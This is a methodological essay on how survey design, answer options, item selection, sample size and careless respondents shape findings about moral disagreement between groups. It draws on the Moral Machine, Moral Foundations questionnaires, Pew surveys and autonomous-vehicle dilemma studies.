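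One crude correction is to subtract each nation's average over all six concerns from its score on each one, which removes any general tendency to give high or low ratings. Japan and New Zealand scored almost the same on purity, 2.63 and 2.58, but their averages over all concerns were 2.73 and 3.22. After the correction, Japan is at −0.10 on purity and New Zealand at −0.64, a gap of more than half a point. The correction assumes that the two countries have the same overall level of moral concern, which may be false, and purity is the least comparable of the six. Still, both calculations are defensible, and whether researchers find a difference on purity depends on which one they use.

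In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, women and Black respondents rated most values for AI slightly higher than other respondents did. Because the gap runs in the same direction on most values, it could reflect either a difference in moral concern or a difference in how readily people choose high ratings. The question that asked respondents to pick only five of twelve values avoids this problem, because nobody could choose them all.

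Anchoring vignettes, which King and colleagues introduced in 2004, directly measure how people use a rating scale. Respondents rate themselves and a few fictional people on the same scale. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so if two groups rate the fictional people differently, they are probably using the scale differently.

Suppose a survey on loyalty describes Anna, who never helps her neighbours, and Ben, who spends one evening a month helping them. One respondent gives Anna 1, Ben 4 and herself 3. Another gives Anna 1, Ben 2 and himself 3. Both rate themselves 3, but she places herself between Anna and Ben, while he places himself above both. Researchers can replace each self-rating with one of five positions: below Anna, level with her, between the two, level with Ben, or above him. This lets them compare groups without assuming that a 3 means the same to everyone.

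In one of King and colleagues' examples, people in China reported having more say in their government than people in Mexico did. Correcting their answers with vignettes reversed the order.

The method assumes that people rate the fictional characters by the same standard as themselves, and that they all understand the descriptions in the same way. The second assumption is hard to meet for moral questions. If a vignette described a man who lies to protect his brother from the police, some respondents would see loyalty and others only dishonesty, so their ratings of him would reflect the disagreement that the survey was meant to measure. Vignettes about plain behaviour are less likely to cause this problem.

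### Answers that mix two tendencies

A question that measures two things at once can also produce a misleading average. In an ordinary dilemma, someone who refuses to sacrifice one person to save five may have a strong aversion to causing harm or may give little weight to the number of lives saved, and there is no way to tell which from the answer.

Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski (2015) separated them with a method called process dissociation, which uses pairs of dilemmas. In one version, the harmful act brings about a better outcome, such as torturing a suspect to find a bomb that would kill many people. In the other, it doesn't, because the bomb would only splash paint. Let *U* be the probability that a person's answer follows the outcomes. If it doesn't, let *D* be the probability that it follows an aversion to harm. People reject the harmful act with probability

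$$P(\text{reject, harm helps}) = (1-U)\,D$$

$$P(\text{reject, harm doesn't help}) = U + (1-U)\,D$$

Subtracting the first probability from the second gives *U*, and dividing the first by 1 − *U* gives *D*.

Two groups can reject the sacrifice equally often and still differ on both tendencies.

| | *U* | *D* | Reject when harm helps | Reject when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
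| Group B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 40% | 90% |

A survey that asked only about sacrifices that save lives would find no difference between these groups, even though B both cares more about outcomes and is more averse to harm.

In a reanalysis of 40 studies with 6,100 participants, Friesdorf and colleagues found that men were more willing than women to accept harm for a better outcome (Cohen's *d* = 0.52). Women had a stronger aversion to harm (*d* = 0.57), while men gave only slightly more weight to outcomes (*d* = 0.10). Both differences made men more willing to accept harm, so a measure that mixes the two still showed the gap. But it didn't show that the gap came mainly from aversion to harm.

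These gaps are also larger than most of the gender differences in online surveys. On the Harvard website used by Hauser and colleagues, women were more likely than men to permit the sacrifice in both Ned's and Frank's cases. One dilemma therefore isn't enough to measure a general tendency. Process dissociation is also limited, because it treats a general reluctance to act as an aversion to harm.

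Questionnaires can also combine different tendencies in a single score. In a meta-analysis of nearly 500,000 people who took the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire, fairness scores rose very slightly with age (a correlation of 0.06). The revised version measures two kinds of fairness, equality and proportionality, separately. Zakharin and Bates gave it to 830 Americans and 1,659 Britons and found that support for equality fell with age in both countries (−0.15 in standardised units in the United States), while support for proportionality rose in the United States (0.12) and stayed flat in Britain. Assuming the two concerns correlate at about 0.2, the average Atari and colleagues found, a score combining them would have an age effect of only about −0.02 among the Americans. Older and younger Americans would appear to agree about fairness, even though the older ones supported equality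 less and proportionality more.

Zakharin and Bates suggest that better questions may also explain why they found stronger links between age and loyalty, authority and purity than the meta-analysis did. That is possible, but a New Zealand study using the original questionnaire found links at least as strong, so differences between the samples may matter more than the questions.

It is also unclear how the new questions affect gender gaps. Atari and colleagues found almost no gap on care, and suggested that the original questions had partly measured compassion and nurturing. But women scored clearly higher on care in both of Zakharin and Bates's samples, which used the same new questions. Perhaps the gap really is smaller in most of the 19 nations than in Britain and the United States.

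### What to do with a single forced choice

The usual tests don't work for a single question. If one group's average is 0.1 higher, its view may be 0.1 higher, or its view may be 0.5 higher and its intercept 0.4 lower. One observed gap can't determine both differences, however many people answer. The same problem arises when people choose between two options, except that the intercept becomes a threshold, the point at which a person switches from one option to the other.

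Forced choice removes some of the distortions that affect ratings. A Moral Machine player has no scale on which to be cautious or extreme and no statement to agree with, so differences in scale use are unlikely to explain why men and women differ by only a few points there. Men and women could still understand the choice differently. One player may spare a woman because he thinks men should protect women, and another because she assumes the woman is more likely to have young children.

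To check whether a question measures the same thing in every group, researchers can ask each person for many choices that involve the same preference, then see whether people from different groups who answer the others alike also answer each one alike. A Moral Machine session has only two dilemmas about gender, too few to measure one player's view well, but the website's huge sample allows a rougher check. If the gap between male and female players is about the same whether the characters are athletes, executives or elderly people, it probably concerns women in general. If it appears only for some characters, players may be reacting to something else about those characters. Researchers can also hold short interviews, asking a few dozen people from each group what they took the question to be about. Paired dilemmas like those of Friesdorf and colleagues are especially useful when researchers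 already suspect which two tendencies an answer combines.

### Does a comparison need full invariance?

A questionnaire can fail an invariance test even if everyone understands it in the same way. *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse* compared health professionals in California, urban France and urban China and reached only the configural level. It suggests that respondents may have interpreted the wording differently, but its other possible explanations include different pressures to give a respectable answer and different survey formats. The Californian survey was entirely online, while some French and Chinese respondents used paper.

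Welzel and colleagues (2021) go further and argue that researchers exaggerate the problem. In their view, much non-invariance arises because response scales have fixed ends. When nearly everyone in a country chooses 4 or 5, the answers vary little, so they correlate weakly and the loadings differ from those in a country where opinion is spread out. Answers to the moral questionnaires also cluster near the ends of the scale. In Zakharin and Bates's samples, care averaged about 4 out of 5, with many people near the maximum, while purity averaged about 2.2, with many near the minimum. Welzel and colleagues also argue that a measure has been shown to be useful if national averages relate to other facts about countries as theory predicts, whether or not it passes the invariance test.

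Meuleman and colleagues (2022) reply that statistical models designed for ordered answer categories can handle crowding at the ends of a scale. They also consider the appeal to outside evidence circular, because a correlation between national averages and anything else is meaningful only if the averages are comparable. They give two worked examples in which violations of invariance lead to substantially wrong conclusions.

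Welzel and colleagues are probably right that a failed test shouldn't automatically end a comparison. But their defence works best for large differences between countries. As with self-selection, errors too small to affect those differences could completely hide a small gap between two groups. Showing that groups barely differ therefore requires stricter measurement than showing that they differ a lot.

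Approximate methods such as alignment are a reasonable compromise, but a threshold like 25% counts how many intercepts differ and ignores how much they change the gap in question. Estimating how differently groups might plausibly use the scale, and adding that to the uncertainty, would be more informative. In the bail study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, men's fairness ratings were between 0.15 points lower and 0.25 points higher than other respondents', on a scale from 1 to 7. If men with the same view might also give ratings up to 0.2 points higher or lower, the range widens to between −0.35 and 0.45. This wider range is a much weaker basis for calling the groups alike, but even its upper end is only about half the gap between very liberal and very conservative respondents.

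## How much do the wording, the options and the choice of topic matter?

Researchers' choice of questions can create or remove a group difference even when the sample is good and everyone reads the questions the same way. The topic probably matters most. In one survey of American adults, Republicans and Democrats were 47 percentage points apart on whether abortion is morally wrong, but only 5 points apart on extramarital affairs. The answer options matter too, most obviously in the Moral Machine, where players could not say that a car should ignore age and sex.

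### An option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. A random half had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other half could also answer that the car should treat the lives of men and women equally.

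Among respondents who were forced to choose, 87.7% saved the women, but among those who could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did so. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two versions, so both halves should have held similar views. Nearly all of the 87.7% would therefore have preferred equal treatment if it had been an option.

Bigman and Gray's forced-choice results match the Moral Machine's in direction but not in size, although Bigman and Gray consider them a close match. Moral Machine players probably spared the women in only 55 to 60% of gender dilemmas. When a policy question is about gender alone, people with a slight preference give the same answer as people with a strong one. In a crash dilemma, other features, such as who is crossing legally, can easily outweigh a slight preference. So even two forced-choice formats can produce very different percentages from the same weak preference.

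The Moral Machine team disputed the new result. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out that the first two options contain the word "kill" and the third doesn't, which makes the third more attractive. An equally accurate version would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already tried a less flattering wording in a second study, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 points lower than in the first study. (The second study also used a different online panel, so the wording may not account for the whole drop.)

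After 13 dilemmas, Moral Machine players could also open a page with nine sliders, one for each preference Awad and colleagues studied. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and leaving it in the middle expressed equal concern. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, most preferences that had looked strong in the dilemmas still looked strong, including the one for sparing the young. But for gender, fitness and social status, the most common position was the middle, although players had favoured people of higher status in the dilemmas.

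The slider results are weaker evidence than they seem, because each slider started at an estimate based on the player's own forced choices, and players who wanted equality usually had to move it. The two teams also disagree less than their exchange suggests. Both found that people mostly don't want cars to consider gender, and they mainly disagree about age.

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) offer a better test of the objection about wording in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. They argue that "treat equally" is too vague to guide a car, which has to hit somebody. In their view, people want impartiality, meaning that certain facts about the victims don't influence the decision. An impartial car still needs a rule, so the researchers offered three: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Their example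 of the alternating option mentions killing as plainly as the other answers do.

The 102 participants each answered nine questions, which tested each rule in one dilemma about gender, one about status and one about age. They chose the impartial option 90% of the time for gender, 74% for status and 41% for age. Staying on course was the most popular rule, chosen 76% of the time, compared with 67% for choosing at random and 61% for alternating.

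| How the third option describes equal treatment | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both lives equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 98% | 77% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 93% | 61% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) | 90% | 41% |

Support for ignoring age drops by almost half as the wording gets blunter, while support for ignoring gender barely falls. So the objection about wording seems largely right for age, but largely wrong for gender, though the samples differ and the last one is small, with a margin of error of up to about 10 points.

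Age may be different because people have more than one idea of equality. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* distinguishes equal treatment, which rules out considering age, from equal consideration, which allows it because a child has more life left to enjoy. In its experiment, participants driving along a road had to hit one of two people. About 90% saved a child over an adult or an elderly person, and 72% saved an adult over an elderly person. Some of them may have thought they were giving everyone equal consideration.

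### What a forced choice may hide

*How does the method change what we measure?* compares virtual-reality and text versions of traffic dilemmas. It notes that choosing victims by age or gender conflicts with the rules of a German government ethics commission. Someone who agrees with the commission still has to pick a victim in the Moral Machine. Their answer is then only a tie-breaker, but researchers can't distinguish it from a real preference.

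This could hide a large group difference. Let *q* be the share of a group who want equal treatment, *t* the share of those people who spare the young when forced to choose, and *s* the share of everyone else who do. Then

$$\text{share sparing the young} = q\,t + (1-q)\,s$$

A forced choice can hide a gap between groups. Suppose 90% of group A and 30% of group B want the young and the old treated equally, but the survey makes everyone choose whom to spare. If people in both groups spare the young 75% of the time, whether or not they want equal treatment, the results won't show the 60-point gap. A forced choice can also create a gap. Suppose 90% of both groups want equal treatment, but when forced to choose, those people spare the young 80% of the time in one group and 60% in the other. If everyone else chooses alike in both groups, the results will be 18 points apart.

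Awad and colleagues reply that players who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it and chosen by other features. If millions had done so, they argue, the preference for the young would have vanished. But it would vanish only if almost everyone ignored age. The Moral Machine's figure for age, an AMCE of 0.49, would also result if 51% of players ignored age and the other 49% always spared the young. Two groups with the same AMCE could therefore contain very different numbers of people who think age is irrelevant.

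Bigman and Gray's article reports the "equal" answer only for the whole sample, so it is unknown whether groups differ in how often they chose it. The totals do limit how large a difference could be. Only 2.1% of people, about 26 respondents, rejected equal treatment of men and women. About half of the sample were women, so even if all 26 were of one sex, the gap between the sexes would be about 4 points. On the question of age, 23% rejected equal treatment, so two groups that each made up half the sample could differ by as much as 45 points. Any large hidden difference is therefore much more likely to be in answers about age than in answers about gender.

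The data to check this probably exist already. Bigman and Gray recorded age and gender, and they published their data. About 586,000 Moral Machine players used the sliders, and almost the same number gave demographic details, which suggests that they were mostly the same people. If so, researchers could compare how often each demographic group moved a slider to the middle.

Some evidence from other moral questions suggests that groups differ in whether they see a question as a moral one. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports two Pew Research Center surveys of randomly recruited American adults, one with 3,605 respondents and one with 8,937. Respondents could call a behaviour morally wrong, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. The tables in the *Appendix* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) show that 4% of men and 3% of women consider eating meat wrong, but 49%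 of men and 59% of women call it "not a moral issue". The age gap on that answer is wider, with 43% of people under 30 and 61% of those aged 65 and over choosing it. A survey that offered only "wrong" and "not wrong" would have missed both differences.

### The same dilemma under different instructions

Smaller changes to a dilemma can also shift answers more than most group differences do. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, asked Americans whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its one passenger or one pedestrian. Of those given five seconds to answer, 21.5% chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those given thirty seconds. People told to imagine being the passenger made that choice about 10 percentage points more often than people told to imagine being the pedestrian.

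The effect of time is less certain than the effect of perspective. The researchers dropped a quarter of the participants, mostly for answering too slowly in the fast condition or too quickly in the slow one. So they may have been comparing naturally quick people with naturally slow ones.

The gender gap also varied between versions. In the first study, women's odds of sacrificing the pedestrian were 0.59 times men's. If 35% of men did so, about 24% of women would, a gap of 11 points. Frank and colleagues detected a gap in the same direction in four of their six online studies and no gap in the other two. One of those two had only 302 participants, and its results were consistent with both no gap and a gap of 14 points. The other had 594, and its best estimate was a gap of less than 2 points in the opposite direction, so someone who had run only that study would have concluded that men and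 women agree about passengers and pedestrians.

### Principles and particular wrongs

People can also seem more or less divided depending on whether they judge a principle or a particular act. In February 2022, the polling company YouGov showed 1,598 people in Britain and 2,375 in the United States pairs of short stories about wrongdoing and asked which act was worse. In one pair, a man lies about how much time he has taken off work, and another leaves his dog out in the rain as punishment. Each of the 74 stories described a breach of one of the five concerns in the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Each respondent made six comparisons and could also answer that the two acts were about equally bad.

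The researchers who designed the experiment used the answers to estimate a severity, α, for every story. Leaving out ties, the model gives the probability that someone judges story *j* worse than story *k* as

$$P(j \text{ worse than } k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_j - \alpha_k)}}$$

If the two stories are equally severe, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if *j* is one unit more severe and 88% if it is two units more severe. The researchers estimated the severities separately for people on the left and on the right. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.94 in Britain and 0.91 in the United States. Even between strongly liberal and strongly conservative Americans, the correlation was 0.82.

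In April 2023, another 2,321 Americans compared items from the questionnaire. Some chose which of two statements they agreed with more, and others chose which of two considerations was more relevant to their moral thinking. The correlation was only 0.37 between left and right, and 0.05 between the two ends of the scale. Both estimates are imprecise, but they are far below the figures for the stories. Respondents compared pairs in both experiments, so the format can't explain the difference. Groups defined by age, education, gender, race and income showed the same pattern.

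Questionnaires may exaggerate moral division, since most of the disagreement goes away when everyone judges the same act. When asked how much they value authority, people may give the answer that suits their politics. One person may also imagine a child being rude to a parent, while another imagines a soldier disobeying an order.

The other reading is that the stories miss the division. Their writers deliberately left out political content and references to particular social groups. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that views on a subject like abortion may come from politics and reveal little about moral intuition. That is a good reason in a study of whether moral intuitions divide left from right. It matters less for designing a chatbot, because users will ask about abortion wherever their opinions came from.

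There is also a statistical problem with comparing the two correlations, because a correlation depends on how much the items vary as well as on how much the groups disagree. The stories ranged from minor lapses to appalling acts, while the questionnaire items were much closer together in importance. Suppose each side's score for an item is a shared score plus a deviation of its own, and the deviations have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the shared scores have a standard deviation of σ, the correlation between the two sides is

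$$r = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 0.3^2}$$

The correlation is 0.92 when σ is 1 and 0.41 when σ is 0.25. These are close to the real American figures, although in this example the two sides disagree by the same amount in both cases.

Part of the contrast may therefore come from the spread of the items. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because for every concern except loyalty, political leaning also shifted judgments of the stories less than judgments of the questionnaire items. But the experiment could easily have missed moderate disagreements about single stories, since each appeared in only about 380 American comparisons. Paired comparisons also can't show whether one group judges everything more harshly. An earlier study of 416 Americans, who rated similar stories one at a time, found a strong link between politics and judgments about purity.

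Both readings are probably right, but about different topics. Questionnaires seem to overstate how differently people judge everyday wrongdoing, and the stories provide little evidence of how far apart people are on public controversies.

### Unfamiliar dilemmas and contested issues

Gaps between political parties can be very large on controversial topics. Evans and Corichi found that 71% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats consider abortion morally wrong, and 59% and 20% say the same of homosexuality (both groups include people who lean towards the party). Democrats were more likely to consider the death penalty morally wrong, by 48% to 20%, and being extremely rich, by 29% to 7%.

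Religious groups that barely differed over trolley problems on the Harvard website differ much more over abortion. In the Pew Research Center data, 55% of Catholics, 60% of Protestants and 23% of people with no religion consider abortion wrong.

The Harvard respondents were volunteers, and twenty years separate the two studies, so they differ in more than topic. A comparison within one survey avoids this problem, because the same 3,605 Americans answered the questions on abortion and on extramarital affairs, using the same three options. On affairs, the three religious groups were only 6 points apart. Neither recruitment nor the answer options can explain why the groups were further apart on abortion.

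Differences between countries also depend on the topic. Pew Research Center's *In 25-country survey, Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) found that the share who consider homosexuality wrong ranges from 5% in Sweden and Germany to 96% in Nigeria. Countries were much less divided in the Moral Machine on sparing the young or sparing more lives, where they leaned the same way and differed only in how strongly. In the Pew survey, a majority in every country disapproves of extramarital affairs, from 53% in France to 92% in Indonesia and Turkey. Sweden and Germany agree about homosexuality, but 59% of Swedes and only 25% of Germans consider using marijuana wrong.

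Gender and education can matter a good deal, even though their effects were the most consistently weak in the studies of dilemmas and fairness. In Greece, 40% of men and 20% of women consider homosexuality wrong. In Spain and South Korea, women are 22 percentage points more likely than men to object to pornography. In Mexico, 70% of adults without a secondary education consider marijuana use wrong, compared with 39% of those with one. Pew Research Center highlighted these countries because their gaps are wide, so they aren't typical. Still, these gaps rule out any general claim that men and women, or more and less educated people, hold the same moral views.

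People who share a religion don't always agree either. In Spain, 40% of Christians consider abortion wrong, compared with 7% in Sweden. Among Muslims, the share is 93% in Indonesia and a third in Israel. A survey that pooled believers across countries would average over these differences and could easily understate the effect of religion in any one country.

### How the choice of items decides the headline

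Depending on which of the 15 behaviours in the American surveys you pick, you could conclude that groups differ a lot or only a little. The table shows the average gap between groups of Americans, in percentage points and ignoring direction, for two sets of five behaviours.

| Behaviours | Republicans and Democrats | White evangelicals and people with no religion | Under 30 and 65 or over | Men and women |
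|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affairs, alcohol, contraceptives, eating meat, IVF | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Abortion, homosexuality, pornography, the death penalty, assisted dying | 33 | 46 | 13 | 6 |

A researcher who asked only about the first set could truthfully report that party, religion, age and gender make little difference to moral judgment, but one who asked only about the second would report that the country is deeply divided by party and religion.

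The contrast arises partly because groups can't differ much on a question that nearly everyone answers the same way. Americans nearly all agree about the first set, with 90% calling affairs wrong and at most 16% objecting to any of the other four. Only 4% object to eating meat, so two groups of equal size couldn't differ by more than 8 points. Opinion on the second set is much more evenly split, which makes large gaps possible but doesn't guarantee them. For example, 29% of Americans consider gambling wrong, but the gap between the youngest and oldest adults is 4 points and the gap between men and women is 1.

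Averaging over topics can also hide differences. Adults aged 65 and over are 22 points more likely than those under 30 to object to pornography, and 23 points less likely to object to being extremely rich. Across the 15 behaviours, the gap between these age groups averages 10 points if its direction is ignored, but only 2 if gaps in opposite directions cancel. On average, young adults would call 4.8 of the 15 behaviours wrong and older adults 4.5, so a survey that reported only a single score for moral strictness would show almost no effect of age.

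None of these lists is a neutral sample of moral questions. Evans and Corichi looked for behaviours that are at least partly in dispute, leaving out murder, stealing and things that everyone accepts, so their averages probably overstate how much groups differ over morality in general. Hauser and colleagues avoided the disputed topics of abortion and euthanasia and asked about runaway trains instead. Nobody has a complete list of moral questions to sample at random, so an average gap always describes the questions someone chose.

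These choices also affect tests of AI systems. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) compared language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4o, with national averages on 19 topics from the World Values Survey and eight from an earlier Pew Research Center survey. They treated the World Values Survey averages as the "empirical ground truth" of moral attitudes. For the Pew questions, they scored "morally acceptable" as 1, "morally unacceptable" as −1 and "not a moral issue" as 0. A country where everyone says drinking is not a moral issue would get the same score as one split evenly between people who find it acceptable and people who find it unacceptable, and a model could match that score without distinguishing the two.

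## When does failing to find a difference show that there is none?

Even a survey that asks a representative sample good questions can miss a group difference if it has too few respondents or their answers are noisy. A null result is good evidence of similarity only if the study would probably have detected a difference large enough to matter. Researchers often skip this check. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one social psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied only on a result that wasn't statistically significant.

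### How large a gap can a study detect?

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

Suppose *n* people in each of two groups answer a yes-or-no question once, and a share *p* of them say yes. The gap between the groups then has a standard error of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At the usual 5% level, a gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. But if the true gap were exactly that size, chance would push the observed gap below the cut-off half the time. To succeed 80% of the time, a study needs a true gap 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total, the figure that Gelman (2023) uses in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. So

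$$\text{smallest detectable gap} \approx 2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| People in each group | Smallest detectable gap when opinion is near 50% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 28 points |
| 100 | 20 points |
| 500 | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points |
| 10,000 | 2 points |
| 250,000 | 0.4 points |

Halving the detectable gap takes four times as many people, because *n* is under a square root.

According to Rahwan's methods form for the Moral Machine, "there was no power calculation". The team had little need for one with the full sample, which gave the study 80% power to detect a gap of about 0.3 points between men and women.

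But low power could easily explain a null result within a small country. If the 101 players in the smallest national sample were 27 women and 74 men, and each made one decision, the smallest detectable gender gap would be about 31 percentage points. If only a quarter of them had stated their gender, as was true across the whole website, the smallest detectable gap would be over 60 points.

The same problem affects small pools of raters. Aroyo and colleagues had 104 people rate chatbot conversations. Even if those people split evenly into only four ethnic groups, two groups would have to differ by about 39 percentage points on a single conversation for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

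Groups get small quickly when they are defined by several traits at once. A survey of 1,000 adults includes about 500 women. If a quarter of them are in the oldest age group and a quarter of those are very religious, about 31 remain. Comparing them with 31 similar men could reliably detect only a gap of 36 points or more. The Moral Machine probably has around 8,000 such women, so researchers could use its data to study combinations of traits that ordinary surveys are too small to examine.

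### Repeated answers are not new people

Many studies collect far more answers than they have respondents. If a person answers the same question twice, the second answer adds little information about the person's group, because it will usually match the first. Let *m* be the number of answers from each person and ρ the correlation between two answers from the same person. Then

$$\text{effective number of answers} = \frac{\text{total answers}}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

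In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated six of the choices up to twenty times over two weeks. Their larger study analysed 5,544 answers to the repeated choices, but these came from only 52 people.

That is about 924 answers to each choice, or 18 per person. On one controversial choice, 63% of answers favoured the first patient, and people gave their own more common answer 86% of the time. These figures imply that ρ is about 0.55, so the 924 answers carry about as much information as 90 answers from different people. If someone used them to compare 26 men with 26 women and treated every answer as independent, they would conclude that the study could detect a gap of 9 points, but the gap would have to be about 30 points. More sessions with the same 52 people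 would barely help, because the effective number of answers can't rise above 52/0.55, or about 95.

Correlation between decisions by the same player is a small problem for the Moral Machine, because its dataset is large mostly due to the number of players, not the number of decisions each one made. Even if two gender decisions by the same player had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gender gap would be only 22% larger than if they were independent.

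If researchers want to generalise beyond the scenarios they tested, those scenarios are a sample too. On the Harvard website used by Hauser and colleagues, the gender gaps in Ned's, Oscar's and Frank's cases (12, 7 and 4 points) have a standard deviation of about 4 points, though part of that is sampling error. As an estimate of the average gap for scenarios of this kind, the mean of these three has a standard error of roughly 4/√3, or 2.3 points, and a million more respondents wouldn't reduce it.

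A mixed-effects model estimates how much results vary between people and between scenarios, and counts both as sources of uncertainty. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used one to study how consistently 404 people answered six repeated kidney dilemmas. The estimated variation between people was nearly six times its standard error, but the estimated variation between scenarios was only 1.4 times its standard error because there were just six scenarios.

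When researchers compare national averages, the number of countries matters more than the number of respondents. With 23 countries, as in Awad and colleagues' analysis of relational mobility, a study has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is about 0.56 or higher. A null result for some other national trait would therefore be weak evidence that no correlation exists, even if tens of thousands of people had taken part.

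### Differences between differences

Researchers often want to know whether a group difference is larger on one question than on another. Statisticians call this an interaction, and detecting one takes far more data than detecting a group difference on a single question.

Take an experiment in which *N* people, half of them liberals and half conservatives, each rate one of two algorithms. The overall gap compares *N*/2 liberals with *N*/2 conservatives. The interaction is the gap for one algorithm minus the gap for the other, so it depends on four averages of only *N*/4 people each. If σ is the standard deviation of ratings, the standard errors are

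$$SE_{\text{overall gap}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}} \qquad\qquad SE_{\text{interaction}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Gelman assumes that an interaction is typically half as large as the overall effect, as when the gap is 25 points for one algorithm and 15 for the other. Its standard error is also twice as large, so the ratio of the interaction to its standard error is a quarter of the ratio for the overall effect. Detecting it with the same power therefore takes 4², or 16, times as many people. A study with 80% power for the overall gap has 10% power for such an interaction. If the estimate does reach significance, it will on average be more than three times the interaction's true size.

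The factor of 16 depends on that assumption. If the gap is 40 points for one algorithm and zero for the other, the interaction is twice the overall gap, and detecting it takes no more people than detecting that gap. Lima and colleagues found something close to this for hiring, where liberals and conservatives agreed about the fair algorithm and disagreed about the affirmative one.

The null result for politics in the bail experiment is much less informative. Roughly 150 people rated each version. If half were liberals and half conservatives, the political gap would have had to differ between two versions by about 0.65 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if liberals and conservatives disagreed considerably more about an affirmative bail algorithm than about a fair one, an experiment of this size would often miss it.

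Some researchers note that an effect was significant in one group but not the other, instead of testing the interaction. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this among the reasons that so many small studies appear to find interactions. Suppose a change in wording shifts women's answers by 10 points and men's by 7, each with a standard error of 4. Only the women's shift is significant, but the difference between the shifts is 3 points with a standard error of 5.7, so there is no good evidence that men and women react differently.

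### Careless and automated answers

Noise also makes the gap itself smaller. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another would say yes, but 20% of each group click at random. Random clickers say yes half the time, so the first group's share becomes 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%, while the second group's share stays at 50%. If a share *c* of both groups clicks at random,

$$\text{observed gap} = (1-c) \times \text{true gap}$$

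The Moral Machine's results limit how much random clicking there could have been. Players spared the young in about 74.5% of the age dilemmas. Even if every serious player always spared the young, at most 51% of the decisions could have been random. If the random share was the same for men and women and in every kind of dilemma, random clicking could have reduced a true gender gap of at most about 12 points to the 6 that the data suggest.

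But carelessness often differs between groups, and it can then create a false gap between them as well as hide a real one. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) analysed a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 Americans who had signed up for online polls. The survey included four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no, such as whether the respondent had visited the International Space Station. One in ten said they had, and 18% said yes to at least one of the four questions. That 18% share was 22 points higher among people who said they were Hispanic than among those who said they were White, and 9 points higher among men than women.

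Many of the flagged respondents who said they were Hispanic probably gave a false ethnicity, just as some people falsely claim to be under 30, so Mercer doesn't conclude that Hispanic people answer carelessly.

Such respondents tend to say yes to everything, which inflates support for rare opinions. If 5% of sincere people in two groups hold some view, and insincere respondents say yes half the time, the group whose share of insincere respondents is 22 points higher will appear about 10 points more supportive. Their false claims about age or ethnicity also mix the groups together. If 30% of the people recorded as under 30 are really older and answer as older people do, a true age gap of 10 points shrinks to 7.

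Removing everyone who failed a trap question helped a good deal, cutting the share of respondents who said yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions from 7% to 1%. Keeping only people whom the researchers could match to a voter register raised the share to 12%, because this removed the roughly half of the sample who declined to give a name and address, most of whom seem to have been genuine respondents.

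Chatbots are a newer source of bad survey answers, but they can't explain the older null results. Hauser and colleagues finished collecting answers in 2004 and the Moral Machine team in 2017, both before ChatGPT was released.

The best evidence on AI use in recent surveys comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who take surveys on Prolific with records of 712,930 surveys and tasks they had submitted. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions, with no detectable rise over more than three years. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, so asking closed questions does not prevent people from using ChatGPT. The true share of AI-assisted submissions may be higher than 1%, since most of these workers also used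 other chatbots.

If people use AI for 1% of answers, the change in group differences is negligible. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI help with 10% of answers reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, exactly the 10% reduction that the formula for random clicking predicts. A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer shrinks a gap between groups just as much as random clicking does. Another simulation they cite produced an exaggerated effect, so AI help doesn't always push results towards zero.

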